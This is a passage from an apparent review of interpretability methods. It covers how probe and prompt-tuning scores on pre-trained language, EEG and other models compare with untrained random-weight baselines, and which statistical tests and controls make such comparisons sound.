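where p is the weighted average of the vectors from the prompt, and λ is the prompt's share of the attention. If p and λ hardly vary between inputs, the prompt pushes every input in the same direction, which can be enough to make the network give the same answer every time. Getting the right answer for each input is harder. The prompt is the same for all of them, so the frozen layers have to tell them apart. A trained embedding table doesn't have this limitation, because each word has its own row.

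### Learning facts from other facts

LAMA, a benchmark that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019, tests which facts a language model stores. Its most widely used part has 34,039 facts about 41 relations, such as place of birth. Each relation has a handwritten sentence with a blank, as in "Dante was born in …", and the model has to rank the right word above all others. Petroni and colleagues did not train anything, and they treated the accuracy as a lower bound on what the model stores because better wording might bring out more facts.

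In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021), Zhong, Friedman and Chen replaced the handwritten sentence with trainable vectors, usually five or ten of them between the subject's name and the blank. (This is a different Zhong from the one who studied arithmetic in random transformers.) They kept BERT frozen and fitted a separate prompt for each relation, using 800 facts that are not in LAMA. The best version started from the embeddings of the handwritten words and scored 48.6%, compared with 31.1% for the handwritten sentences. It beat the best earlier method, AutoPrompt, by 6.4 points. AutoPrompt, which searches for words instead of vectors, had scored 42.2%.

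This gain doesn't necessarily mean that BERT stores more facts than researchers had thought. A list of 800 people's birthplaces shows which answers are common, and that helps in guessing where someone else was born. In LAMA, the answer is Antarctica for 72% of the facts about continents and French for 60% of those about native languages. Always giving the most common answer for each relation in the training facts scores 17.3% on average.

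A simple classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name scores 24.6%. It learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names usually belong to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. On the "member of" relation it scores 59.6%, compared with 2.2% for always giving the most common answer.

A tiny change of wording can make a model favour a common answer. BERT answers "bishop" for 9.5% of subjects when the sentence ends with "has the position of …", but for 50.9% when it ends with "has the position of a …", although only 27.3% of the subjects were bishops. An earlier method that chose between wordings by their accuracy on training facts had picked the second one.

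### The same prompts on random networks

Zhong and colleagues also fitted prompts to two random versions of BERT. They redrew every weight in one and only the embeddings in the other. These are the averages over the 41 relations:

| Accuracy on LAMA, % | Pre-trained | Random embeddings | All weights random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt (words) | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Continuous prompt | 48.6 | 20.3 | 16.6 |

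A fully random BERT stores no facts, so its 16.6% score must come from the training facts. Giving each relation's most common answer accounted for 15.9 of those points. Results were similar for other networks. On a slightly different set of facts, continuous prompts scored between 44.6% and 52.7% on four pre-trained networks, and between 16.9% and 19.9% on random versions of them.

When only the embeddings were redrawn, prompts also got some less common answers right, which added a little over 4 points. On "member of", the score was 45.8%, compared with 2.2% on the fully random network. The trained layers seem to help a prompt use the words in a subject's name. They may also copy a word from the name, which often gives the correct answer in LAMA. For example, the Governor of Tasmania has authority in Tasmania. BERT uses the same embedding table for its input and output, so a copied vector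 still maps to the right word when the table is random.

The fully random network therefore probably understates how much a prompt learns from the training facts on a pre-trained network. The clearest case is AutoPrompt, which scored 0% on the random network and so didn't find even the most common answers. On the pre-trained network, it found prompts for six relations that gave the most common answer more than 95% of the time, including one that answered "bishop" for every subject. So AutoPrompt can learn from training facts, and its 0% shows only that its search failed on the random network.

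### Accuracy as a lower bound

Suppose a relation has 1,000 test facts and the answer to 600 of them is French. A network that stores none of these facts will score 60% if a prompt makes it answer "French" every time, so the accuracy of a fitted prompt is not a lower bound on stored knowledge. Handwritten prompts are less of a problem, but even with these BERT can predict an answer without storing the fact, for instance that someone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome.

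Subtracting the random network's 16.6% from BERT's 48.6% leaves 32.0 points. This overstates what BERT stores if prompts learn more from the training facts on a pre-trained network than on a random one, so it isn't a lower bound either. It could also be too low, since BERT may store some of the facts that the random network guessed correctly.

Zhong and colleagues instead split the test facts into 10,546 easy ones and 23,493 hard ones. They called a fact easy if at least one of three models trained on the 800 facts could predict it. The three models were the simple classifier and the two random versions of BERT with all their weights trained.

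| Accuracy, % | All facts | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sentence | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Continuous prompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Continuous prompts beat the handwritten sentences by 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Fewer than a third of the facts are easy, but they probably account for more than half of the overall gain. But the lead over AutoPrompt is nearly as large on hard facts (6.3 points) as on easy ones (7.4), so continuous prompts probably bring out some stored facts that AutoPrompt missed.

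The division isn't exact. BERT got 41.5% of the easy facts right with the handwritten sentences, which involved no training, so it must store or be able to guess many of them. Some of the hard facts may also be predictable from the training data by a method that nobody tried.

The two relations about capital cities are a useful check because almost every answer is different. Always giving the most common answer is right only 0.2% of the time, and the simple classifier scores 0.3%. With no common answer to learn from the training facts, the best continuous prompts scored 60.7%, lower than the 68.0% for the handwritten sentences. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for these relations and that those prompts are hard to find by gradient descent.

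In their survey of this research, *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) say it is unclear whether fitted prompts score higher because they leak new knowledge into the network. The possible remedies they list include a dataset in which all answers are equally common and a correction that makes all answers equally probable when the prompt has no subject. Both reduce the advantage of the most common answer, but a prompt could still learn that "football" in a name goes with FIFA.

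### Prompts that fail on a random GPT-2

*Probing via Prompting* found that prompts learned almost nothing on a randomly initialised network. The researchers turned five language tasks into text for GPT-2 Small to continue. For part-of-speech tagging, GPT-2 receives a sentence followed by one of its words and has to rank the symbol for the right tag above those for the other 47. The researchers also fitted an ordinary probe with a hidden layer to the same networks.

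| Accuracy, % | Majority class | Prompt, random | Prompt, trained | Probe, random | Probe, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 12.58 | 13.14 | 94.28 | 47.89 | 94.01 |
| Types of phrase | 35.66 | 35.98 | 86.66 | 45.24 | 82.09 |
| Named entities | 15.91 | 15.91 | 93.81 | 35.87 | 88.43 |
| Semantic roles | 33.36 | 33.36 | 85.46 | 53.05 | 84.13 |
| Coreference | 78.33 | 78.33 | 90.54 | 78.33 | 87.05 |

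On parts of speech, the gap between the trained and random networks is 81.1 points with the prompt and 46.1 with the probe. The researchers conclude that the prompt learns little by itself and that the trained GPT-2 therefore encodes these properties.

Their own control task casts doubt on the first part of this conclusion. With random tags, the prompt scored 74.5% on the trained network but only 7.7% on the random one, about one percentage point better than always giving the most common tag. A prompt can evidently learn a lot from its training examples when the network's layers are trained. Its failure on a random network therefore doesn't show how much of the 94.28% it learned from the examples.

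The designs of the BERT and GPT-2 studies differ in several ways:

| | BERT, facts | GPT-2, language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained vectors | Usually 5 or 10, at the input only | 200 or 20 positions, with two vectors each at all 12 layers |
| Trained numbers | 3,840 or 7,680 per relation | About 3.7 million or 370,000 per task |
| Training | 800 facts, 10 passes | About 116,000 examples, one pass |
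| Output vectors for the answers | The network's own | New random ones in both networks, never trained |
| Score for the commonest answer | 17.3% on average | 12.6% to 78.3% |

The two studies' scores differ largely because their labels are skewed to different degrees. A continuous prompt scored 16.6% on the facts with the random BERT, where always giving the most common answer scores 17.3%, and 13.1% on the tags with the random GPT-2, where always giving the most common answer scores 12.6%. In both studies the prompt learned little beyond the most common answer. The number of trained vectors can't have made much difference, since the tagging prompt had at least 480 times as many trained parameters as the prompts for BERT and did hardly better relative to the most common answer.

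The output vectors may explain why the ordinary probe did so much better than the prompt on the random GPT-2. The probe trains its own output layer, so it can memorise each word's usual tag. The prompt has to turn the network's final vector towards one of 48 fixed random directions, and nothing in a random network sends nouns in one direction and verbs in another. Trained layers can overcome this problem, as the 94.28% shows.

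One pass through the data may also have been too little training, since random networks can take much longer than pre-trained ones to start learning. The researchers suggest that noise from the random layers interferes. This fits a finding in *Input-Tuning* (2022) that prompts do relatively better when the input is more like the network's pre-training data, since a random network has had no pre-training. Training the prompt for longer, with and without trained output vectors, would help separate these explanations.

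### Reproducing a text from one vector

A trained input vector can also store a whole text. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate vector for each of 50 book passages. They fitted each vector until a frozen language model produced the passage's first token, then the first two, the first three and so on, stopping when they could not add another token within a fixed number of steps. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, reproduced 335 tokens on average from one vector.

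The researchers then redrew the weights of one part of the model at a time and repeated the experiment. SmolLM2 uses the same table for its input embeddings and its output layer, so they gave each its own copy before redrawing either.

| Part with random weights | Tokens reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 335 |
| Input embeddings | 173 |
| Transformer layers | 148 |
| Output layer | 33 |

The fully trained model's own predictions supply nearly three-quarters of the information needed to specify the text. SmolLM2 has about 49,000 possible tokens, so specifying one takes 15.6 bits with no prediction, but only about 4 bits when the model predicts it from the preceding text. The vector supplies most of the remaining information, about 1,200 bits for 335 tokens. Tokens that the model predicted poorly also tended to take more fitting steps.

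Random layers can't predict English, but the model still reproduced 148 tokens with them. The vector must then supply nearly all the information, up to about 2,300 bits if every token needs the full 15.6 bits. A fall in the number of tokens therefore doesn't have to mean that the vector stores less, since some of the fall may come from losing the model's predictions.

Redrawing the output layer lowered the score most. The three losses add up to 651 tokens, almost twice the 335 that the full model reproduced, so they don't show how much of the score came from each part. Redrawing the output layer may have had the largest effect because the trained layers no longer matched it. Trained layers produce vectors that point towards the output rows for likely next tokens. When those rows are random, the same vectors favour unrelated tokens, and one input vector may be unable to correct this at every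 position. Random layers make no such predictions to correct, which could be why they did better with a trained output layer than trained layers did with a random one.

Tarasov and colleagues did not test a model with all its weights random, so the table has no full random-initialisation baseline. They also used one learning rate for all four versions. In a test on ten passages, raising that rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the trained model's average from 370 to 541 tokens. The random versions might also improve, perhaps by more, if the learning rate were tuned for each.

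Reproducing a text doesn't show that the model can use it. When the researchers placed the fitted vector before the original text, SmolLM2's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage fell from 53.6% to 37.0% (chance is 25%). They conclude that the vector steers the model towards particular tokens rather than giving it a usable summary of the passage.

This also helps to explain why prompts failed for GPT-2 with random layers, while a single vector worked for SmolLM2 with random layers. The SmolLM2 vector has to produce only one text, whereas a tagging prompt has to work for thousands of sentences, and extra storage doesn't help with that. When Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors at every layer, as in *Probing via Prompting*, another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, could reproduce 4,096 tokens instead of 402. But the tagging prompt for the random GPT-2 had 200 positions at every layer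 and still learned little more than the most common tag.

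## Judging the gap against the variation among random networks

An untrained copy's weights are random, so whether pre-training appears to help or hurt can depend on which copy is used as the baseline. Jeon and colleagues tested two untrained copies of LaBraM, a pre-trained EEG model, with probes for Alzheimer's disease. One copy reached a ROC-AUC of 0.857 and the other 0.741, where guessing scores 0.5. The pre-trained LaBraM scored about 0.81, so pre-training seems to have lowered the score by 0.05 compared with the first copy and raised it by 0.07 compared with the second.

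This was the largest difference among 18 pairs of draws, and the test recordings came from only four people. To judge a gap, researchers need to know how much scores vary among random networks and how much they vary for other reasons.

### Four sources of variation

| Source | How to measure it | Arm it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Network initialisation | Redraw the untrained copy's weights | Untrained |
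| Probe fitting | Refit the probe on the same activations with a new random seed | Both |
| Data split | Choose different training and test examples | Both |
| Pre-training seed | Repeat the whole pre-training with new starting weights and a new data order | Pre-trained |

The "±" after a score can refer to any of these. Even "five seeds" is ambiguous. In the EEG study, a new seed meant new test subjects on some datasets, but on others the split stayed fixed and the probe scored exactly the same on the pre-trained network every time. Jeon and colleagues report those scores without a "±", since a spread of zero would look like high precision.

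*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that refitting 864 probes on stored activations reproduced all 7,776 test scores exactly. This confirms that the software is deterministic at a fixed seed, but the researchers did not measure how much a different seed would change the scores.

When there are few examples, the gap between a pre-trained network and an untrained one can depend heavily on how the data are split. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, probed two pre-trained brain-scan models and an untrained copy, using scans of 546 people. On one split, a probe for autism diagnosis scored 0.241 on an early layer of a pre-trained model and 0.084 on the untrained copy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap was 0.157 on that split but averaged only 0.023 over 50 splits.

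How much results vary between random initialisations depends on the architecture. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares image networks with brain recordings, untrained transformers gave stable results across seeds, while two kinds of convolutional network varied more. Averaging over many datasets hides this variation. When Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim averaged accuracy over 26 or 27 time-series datasets, the standard deviation across five untrained copies was at most 0.5 points.

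### The Monte Carlo test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test based on many untrained copies. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the many comparisons it made. A probe that finds a property in a random network can mislead researchers in a similar way.

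The test has four steps:

1. Run the full probing procedure on the pre-trained network and record the score.
2. Redraw the network's weights, run the same procedure and record the score.
3. Repeat the second step until there are B random scores.
4. Count the random scores that are at least as high as the pre-trained network's, call the number b, and compute p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The null hypothesis is that the pre-trained network's score is one more draw from the distribution of the random networks' scores. If so, each of the B + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, and the pre-trained network has the highest score with probability 1/(B + 1), which is also the smallest p-value the test can give.

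With B = 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one copy matches the pre-trained network, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With B = 100, the smallest p is 1/101, or 0.0099, and up to four copies can match the pre-trained network before p exceeds 0.05. Reaching a p of 0.05 takes at least 19 copies. With five copies, the smallest p is 0.167, however large the gap.

Using b/B, without the added ones, produces too many false positives, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 copies, b/B is at most 0.05 whenever no more than one copy matches the pre-trained network. Under the null hypothesis this happens with probability 2/21, so a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 9.5% of the time. The error is worse when there are many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 random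 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect. Because zero multiplied by any number is still zero, no correction for multiple tests could remove these false positives.

The "full probing procedure" includes every choice that researchers make by looking at scores. If they report the best of twelve layers for the pre-trained network, they must also take the best of twelve layers for each random copy. If they test each layer separately, they need to correct for twelve tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which the test can't reach with fewer than 239 random copies.

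The p-value is also a poor measure of the size of the gap. In the experiment on place coordinates, the trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the mean of the 100 random copies. A network that scored barely above the best random copy would get the same p-value of 0.0099. It is therefore best to report the gap and the standard deviation of the random scores along with the p-value.

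### Sentiment and parts of speech in BERT

In the first experiment with this test, the researchers took 1,000 sentences from film reviews and averaged BERT's activations over each sentence, one layer at a time. They then fitted linear probes to predict whether a review was positive or negative. They used ten-fold cross-validation, fitting each probe on 900 sentences and testing it on the other 100, until every sentence had been in a test set. They did the same with 100 random copies of BERT.

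Every layer of the pre-trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none significantly beat the random copies. At the usual 0.05 threshold, this means at least five of the 100 copies matched or beat the pre-trained network at each layer. However, BERT's advantage over the average random copy grew in the later layers.

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its vectors have 768 entries, so a linear probe has 769 parameters, and by Cover's count it could fit almost any labelling of 900 sentences. The probes may have overfitted on both the pre-trained and the random networks, which would make a real difference harder to detect. A larger set of reviews might well give a different result.

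The second experiment used part-of-speech tags for the words of 500 sentences, again with ten-fold cross-validation and 100 random copies. Accuracy on the pre-trained network peaked in the middle layers, and only those layers significantly beat the random copies. They also beat the random copies by a much smaller margin than they beat always giving the most common tag. The researchers caution that the other layers still contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers.

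The p-value for any one middle layer is weaker evidence than it would be if only that layer had been tested. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no layer could have passed a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0042.

### Gaps that are not significant

A non-significant gap may be zero, or the study may have been too small to detect it. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested each of their seven time-series models with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the gaps on the different datasets by size and compares the positive ones with the negative ones. They then applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest of the seven p-values by seven, the next by six, and so on. These are the results for four of the models:

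| Model | Mean gap, points | 95% interval | Datasets won / lost | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuTime | 5.19 | 2.80 to 7.85 | 21 / 5 | Below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| MOMENT-Small | 2.29 | −1.20 to 5.46 | 21 / 4 | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| UniTS | 2.24 | 0.80 to 3.83 | 18 / 8 | 0.021 | 0.107 |
| Mantis | 2.56 | −0.29 to 5.45 | 18 / 7 | 0.053 | 0.210 |

Only NuTime's gap remained significant after correction. But the pre-trained MOMENT-Small scored higher than its untrained copies on 21 of 26 datasets, and the interval for its gap runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of more than 5. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim warn against reading such results as evidence that pre-trained and untrained networks perform equally well. Testing more untrained copies would hardly narrow these intervals, because most of the variation is between datasets.

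Researchers who want to show that two arms are nearly equal need an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then test whether the gap is smaller than that in both directions. Rahbar did this for probes that predict which hospital or research centre a brain scan came from. The untrained copy scored 0.956, and the two pre-trained models scored 0.948 and 0.926. Over 200 data splits, the arms were equal to within 0.05 (p < 10⁻⁵⁰).

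That p-value exaggerates the evidence, because all 200 splits reused the same people. Adding more splits would make it smaller without adding information about new scans. Rahbar also points out that the p-value does not account for variation between pre-trained models, of which the study had two.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) is more cautious. On one set of recordings, the pre-trained model REVE scored between 0.563 and 0.578 in three runs, and its untrained copies scored between 0.665 and 0.669. The untrained copies scored higher every time, but the researchers gave no p-value because the test sets overlapped and all the runs used the same 1,187 recordings. On a different dataset, the pre-trained REVE scored 0.793 and three untrained copies scored between 0.687 and 0.696. The gap had opposite signs on the two datasets, even though the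 seeds agreed closely on each.

### One checkpoint and other training runs

The Monte Carlo test can use hundreds of untrained copies, but there is usually only one pre-trained network. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of σ_P across pre-training runs and σ_U across untrained copies. With m pre-training runs and B untrained copies, the gap has a standard error of

√(σ_P² / m + σ_U² / B)

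if we leave aside the probe and the data. Let σ_P be 2 points and σ_U be 1 point. With one pre-trained network and five untrained copies, the standard error is 2.05 points. With 100 untrained copies it is still 2.00, but with five of each it falls to 1.00. Researchers also can't estimate σ_P from a single pre-trained network, so they can't calculate this standard error at all.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about an artefact, meaning one trained network, from claims about the procedure that produced it. They pre-trained BERT 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the new ones, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all 25 at answering questions about a text. Small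 differences in the training recipe may explain part of these two exceptions.

They also developed the Multi-Bootstrap, a method for estimating the uncertainty from both the training runs and the test data. It draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, does the same with the test examples, and recalculates the average score. Repeating this many times shows how much the average would vary. To apply the method to the gap between trained and untrained networks, researchers can resample the untrained copies in the same way. If they have each run's step-0 checkpoint, they can instead resample each trained network together with its own starting weights.

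van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, made such pairs available for small language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. They probed the models for seven properties, including parts of speech and sentiment, and compared each codelength with the one from step 0. The results were mostly consistent across seeds. However, two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers on ordinary benchmarks, and the same two had sudden jumps in their training loss. A single released checkpoint is therefore probably typical of its training procedure, but it could be one of the exceptions.

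With several pre-training runs, a significance test also needs fewer untrained copies. If five trained and three untrained networks are ranked by score, the untrained ones can occupy 56 different sets of positions. If training made no difference to the scores, the probability that all three untrained networks would come last is 1/56, or 0.018.

### A null distribution or a matched reference

Some researchers don't regard random networks as a null distribution. The usual null distribution for a probe comes from a permutation test, in which researchers shuffle the labels many times and refit the probe each time. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, the real labels are equivalent to one more shuffle, so their score would rank first only by chance. Jeon and colleagues used this test to check whether band power carries information about emotions. None of the 500 shuffles scored as high as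 the real labels, which gives a p-value of 1/501, or 0.002.

Comparing a pre-trained network with random redraws tests whether its weights are one more random draw, which nobody believes. Rejecting that hypothesis therefore teaches researchers little, and the result could come from the size of the trained weights instead of anything the network learned. Random networks can also score far above chance. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, which compares language models with brain recordings, calls untrained models a "matched reference" and says that "they are not a chance level". On this view, researchers should estimate the size of the gap and include the variation among untrained copies in its uncertainty.

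The objection is right that pre-trained weights are never just another random draw. It is less convincing about probe scores, which may still be no higher on pre-trained weights than on random ones, as happened when SynFlowNet was probed for drug-likeness. The Monte Carlo test is a reasonable check for this if researchers state which weights they redrew and from what distribution. An estimate of the gap with an interval is more informative because it also shows whether the difference is large enough to matter.

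### Six EEG models and their untrained copies

Jeon and colleagues' October 2026 EEG study shows how much these sources of variation can matter. They compared five publicly released models and one of their own, each with an untrained copy, on five established datasets and four additional tasks.

Their own model prompted the study. On a task in which people imagine moving a hand, a probe on its last layer scored 0.507, close to guessing, while the band-power baseline scored 0.741. A probe on an early layer scored 0.708, so the later layers seemed to have lost the signal. The untrained copy showed almost the same drop, so the architecture caused it rather than the pre-training.

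These are the probe scores on the four additional tasks, with the pre-trained network's score first and the untrained copy's second. The scales differ between tasks. The P300 is a brain response to a noticed event.

| Model | P300 | Sleep stage | Emotion | Imagined movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.768 / 0.703 | 0.596 / 0.461 | 0.165 / 0.139 | 0.344 / 0.288 |
| LaBraM | 0.742 / 0.684 | 0.527 / 0.479 | 0.168 / 0.136 | 0.354 / 0.301 |
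| EEGPT | 0.588 / 0.641 | 0.552 / 0.584 | 0.151 / 0.154 | 0.278 / 0.379 |
| LUNA | 0.615 / 0.568 | 0.568 / 0.593 | 0.165 / 0.174 | 0.316 / 0.344 |
| LuMamba | 0.628 / 0.581 | 0.565 / 0.601 | 0.162 / 0.167 | Not tested |
| The researchers' own | 0.795 / 0.763 | 0.366 / 0.360 | 0.147 / 0.142 | 0.370 / 0.365 |
| Band power (rounded) | About 0.59 | 0.51 to 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.19 | About 0.515 |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

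The untrained copy scored higher than the pre-trained version for three of the six models on sleep and emotion, for two of five on imagined movement, and for one of six on the P300. Band power beat every model on emotion and imagined movement. A small network trained from scratch scored 0.552 on imagined movement, so the recordings did contain a usable signal.

Jeon and colleagues compared two random initialisations of each of the six models on three of the established datasets to see how much an untrained score varies. The two scores differed by 0.030 on average, and the largest difference was 0.115, in the LaBraM example. If such scores are roughly normally distributed, an average difference of 0.030 implies a standard deviation of about 0.027 for one initialisation and 0.012 for the mean of five. A gap of 0.03 measured with a single untrained copy is therefore weak evidence that pre-training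 raised or lowered the score.

### Choosing the layer on test data

A network with twelve layers gives twelve probe scores, each with some random error. The highest test score is likely to be inflated by that error, so reporting it overstates how well the best layer does. Jeon and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer with the best validation score and reporting that layer's test score.

Across 36 combinations of model, dataset and arm, choosing the layer on test data inflated the score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine cases it also made an earlier layer look better than the last one, even though the layer chosen on validation data was worse than the last.

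The bias averaged 0.047 for the pre-trained networks and 0.021 for the untrained copies, so choosing layers on test data would have inflated the gap by about 0.026. Most of this inflation came from the Alzheimer's dataset, which had only four test subjects. A selection rule that uses test scores can therefore make the comparison unfair even when both arms follow it.

### A check with 10% of the labels

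Zhang and Bowman's language model led an untrained network by the most when the probe had few labels. Jeon and colleagues looked for the same effect by cutting the training data to 10%. The gap rose by more than 0.02 in five of 18 cases, but in three of those five the pre-trained network still scored lower than its untrained copy. For example, EEGPT's gap on the Alzheimer's data rose from −0.297 to −0.116.

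They conclude that pre-training gave no general advantage when labels were scarce. But the Alzheimer's dataset has only 347 training examples, so 10% of it is about 35. Some of these probes may have had too few labels to learn much from either the pre-trained or the untrained network.

### Fine-tuning and the learning rate

Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks, training all the weights on each task instead of only a probe. They ran each of the 30 model-dataset pairs five times. Pre-training raised the average score in 23 pairs, but only five of these gains were larger than twice their standard deviation across runs. One decrease in score also passed that threshold.

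This is a stricter standard than a conventional 95% interval for the mean, which excluded zero for seven gains and two losses. After correction for 30 tests, five of those nine results remained significant. A rank test on one pair could not have reached significance at the 5% level, because the smallest two-sided p-value possible with five paired runs is 2/32, or 0.0625. A single run could also be misleading. On one dataset, LaBraM lost 0.060 in one run but gained 0.059 on average over five.

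The choice of learning rate can bias such a comparison. Pre-trained weights often need only small changes, and large steps can undo the pre-training, so researchers usually fine-tune them with a low learning rate. Random weights need to change more. At the same low rate, an untrained copy may still be improving when training stops, and its low score then exaggerates the benefit of pre-training. Jeon and colleagues therefore used a rate of 0.00005 for the pre-trained networks and 0.0005 for the untrained ones.

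Using different rates could in turn favour the untrained copies, so they repeated the comparison with the clearest loss, LUNA on the Alzheimer's data, at three shared rates:

| Learning rate | Pre-trained | Untrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 0.763 | 0.947 | −0.184 |
| 0.00005 | 0.663 | 0.950 | −0.287 |
| 0.0001 | 0.824 | 0.948 | −0.124 |

The pre-trained network scored lower at every rate, so the different rates did not cause the loss. They may have made the loss look larger, since the pre-trained network did best at the highest shared rate and the researchers did not try it at 0.0005. The untrained copy scored almost the same at all three rates, so a low shared rate does not always reduce its score.

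Researchers can also train the randomly initialised copy for longer. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), two image networks that started from random weights were trained for longer than their pre-trained versions. Pre-training still raised accuracy from 88.0% to 91.4% in one network and from 87.8% to 90.5% in the other, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5 points across three seeds.

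## What the gap attributes to pre-training and what it leaves open

If researchers match the trained and untrained arms, tune a probe for each and find a gap much larger than the variation among untrained copies, they can conclude at most that these trained weights make this property easier for this kind of probe to extract than random weights do. Another kind of probe may give a different gap, as it did for Othello boards, and another training run may produce weights that behave differently.

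Researchers often want to claim more than the gap between the trained and untrained networks shows, for example that a network learned grammar from its training text, represents grammar, or uses grammar to predict words. Comparing the network with an untrained copy can't settle any of these claims, and each needs a different comparison.

### Whether the content of the training data mattered

An untrained copy has had no training text at all, so a gap doesn't show which features of the text were responsible. Researchers can investigate this by training a second network on altered text. Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained RoBERTa on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles, then trained new copies on the same sentences with the words shuffled. For one version they kept runs of four words together, and for the most extreme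 version they drew words independently, according to how common each word is. They then froze the networks and probed the final layers with Conneau and colleagues' tasks:

| Accuracy, % | Tense | Subject number | Word content | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 87.8 | 85.1 | 31.8 | 81.8 |
| Shuffled runs of four words | 88.3 | 85.7 | 57.8 | 76.1 |
| Shuffled words | 87.9 | 83.5 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
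| Words drawn independently | 68.5 | 71.3 | 36.6 | 57.4 |

On tense, shuffling the words within training sentences made no difference, while drawing the words independently lowered the score by 19 points. The network apparently needed only to learn which words occur together in a sentence, so a large gap on tense would be poor evidence that it had learned anything from word order. On detecting swapped words, however, shuffling removed nearly all of the advantage that natural text had over independently drawn words.

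Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks, along with an untrained copy. One task was to decide whether two sentences with mostly the same words have the same meaning. The network pre-trained on natural text scored 94.5%, the one pre-trained on shuffled words 89.7% and the untrained copy 56.6%. Pre-training on shuffled words therefore produced about 33 of the 38 points gained by pre-training on natural text. But fine-tuning used sentences in their normal order, so the network pre-trained on shuffled words could have learned about word order then.

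Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained versions of BERT on the same text but with different tasks. BERT normally learns by predicting hidden tokens. They trained one version to predict the remainder when the sum of the hidden token's character codes is divided by five, and another to predict a class from 0 to 4 assigned at random to each hidden token. The scores for untrained BERT come from an earlier study.

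| Accuracy, % | Tense | Subject number | Swapped words | Replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.8 | 67.4 | 50.1 | 50.6 |
| Random classes | 72.1 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 50.4 |
| Character codes | 88.7 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 54.0 |
| Hidden tokens | 88.5 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 61.7 |

Training on character codes produced the full 25-point gain on tense and slightly more than the full gain on subject number. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the training text and model size matter more than the objective.

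In the character-code task, however, a given token always has the same remainder, so the network can predict the remainder by working out which token is probably hidden, as it does in ordinary training. The random classes are therefore a better test of an objective unrelated to language, and they gave much smaller gains on tense and subject number.

Yet a smaller, eight-layer BERT scored 86.1% on tense after training on random classes and 85.9% after training to predict hidden tokens. Without the score of an untrained copy of that size, we can't tell whether the network would have scored almost as well with no training. A study that varies the training task therefore still needs an untrained copy.

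Parra varied the text in a comparison with brain recordings. The study trained 25 networks with the architecture of GPT-2 Small, five each on simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. A penalised linear regression then used each network's activations to predict people's brain responses to English text. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured responses, averaged over the twelve layers:

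| Recordings | Untrained | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 243 sentences | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| Reading 1,000 sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Listening to stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Reading word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

On the first two sets of recordings, the English models beat the code models by 0.053 and 0.059, and both differences were significant after correction for twelve tests. The code models scored about the same as untrained networks, so training on structured text was not enough by itself to raise the score. The English models beat the untrained networks by similar amounts (0.057 and 0.051), but neither difference was significant after the correction, partly because there were only three untrained networks.

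A further experiment replaced each content word in the stories with an invented word, using the same replacement every time the word appeared. Networks trained on this text scored 0.115 on the first set of recordings, compared with 0.107 for the original stories, so the English models' advantage doesn't seem to depend on familiar content words. The comparison between English and code isn't perfectly controlled, because all the networks had the same training budget, which covered the Python files 6.8 times but only about a third of the assembly code.

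### Grammar or neighbouring words

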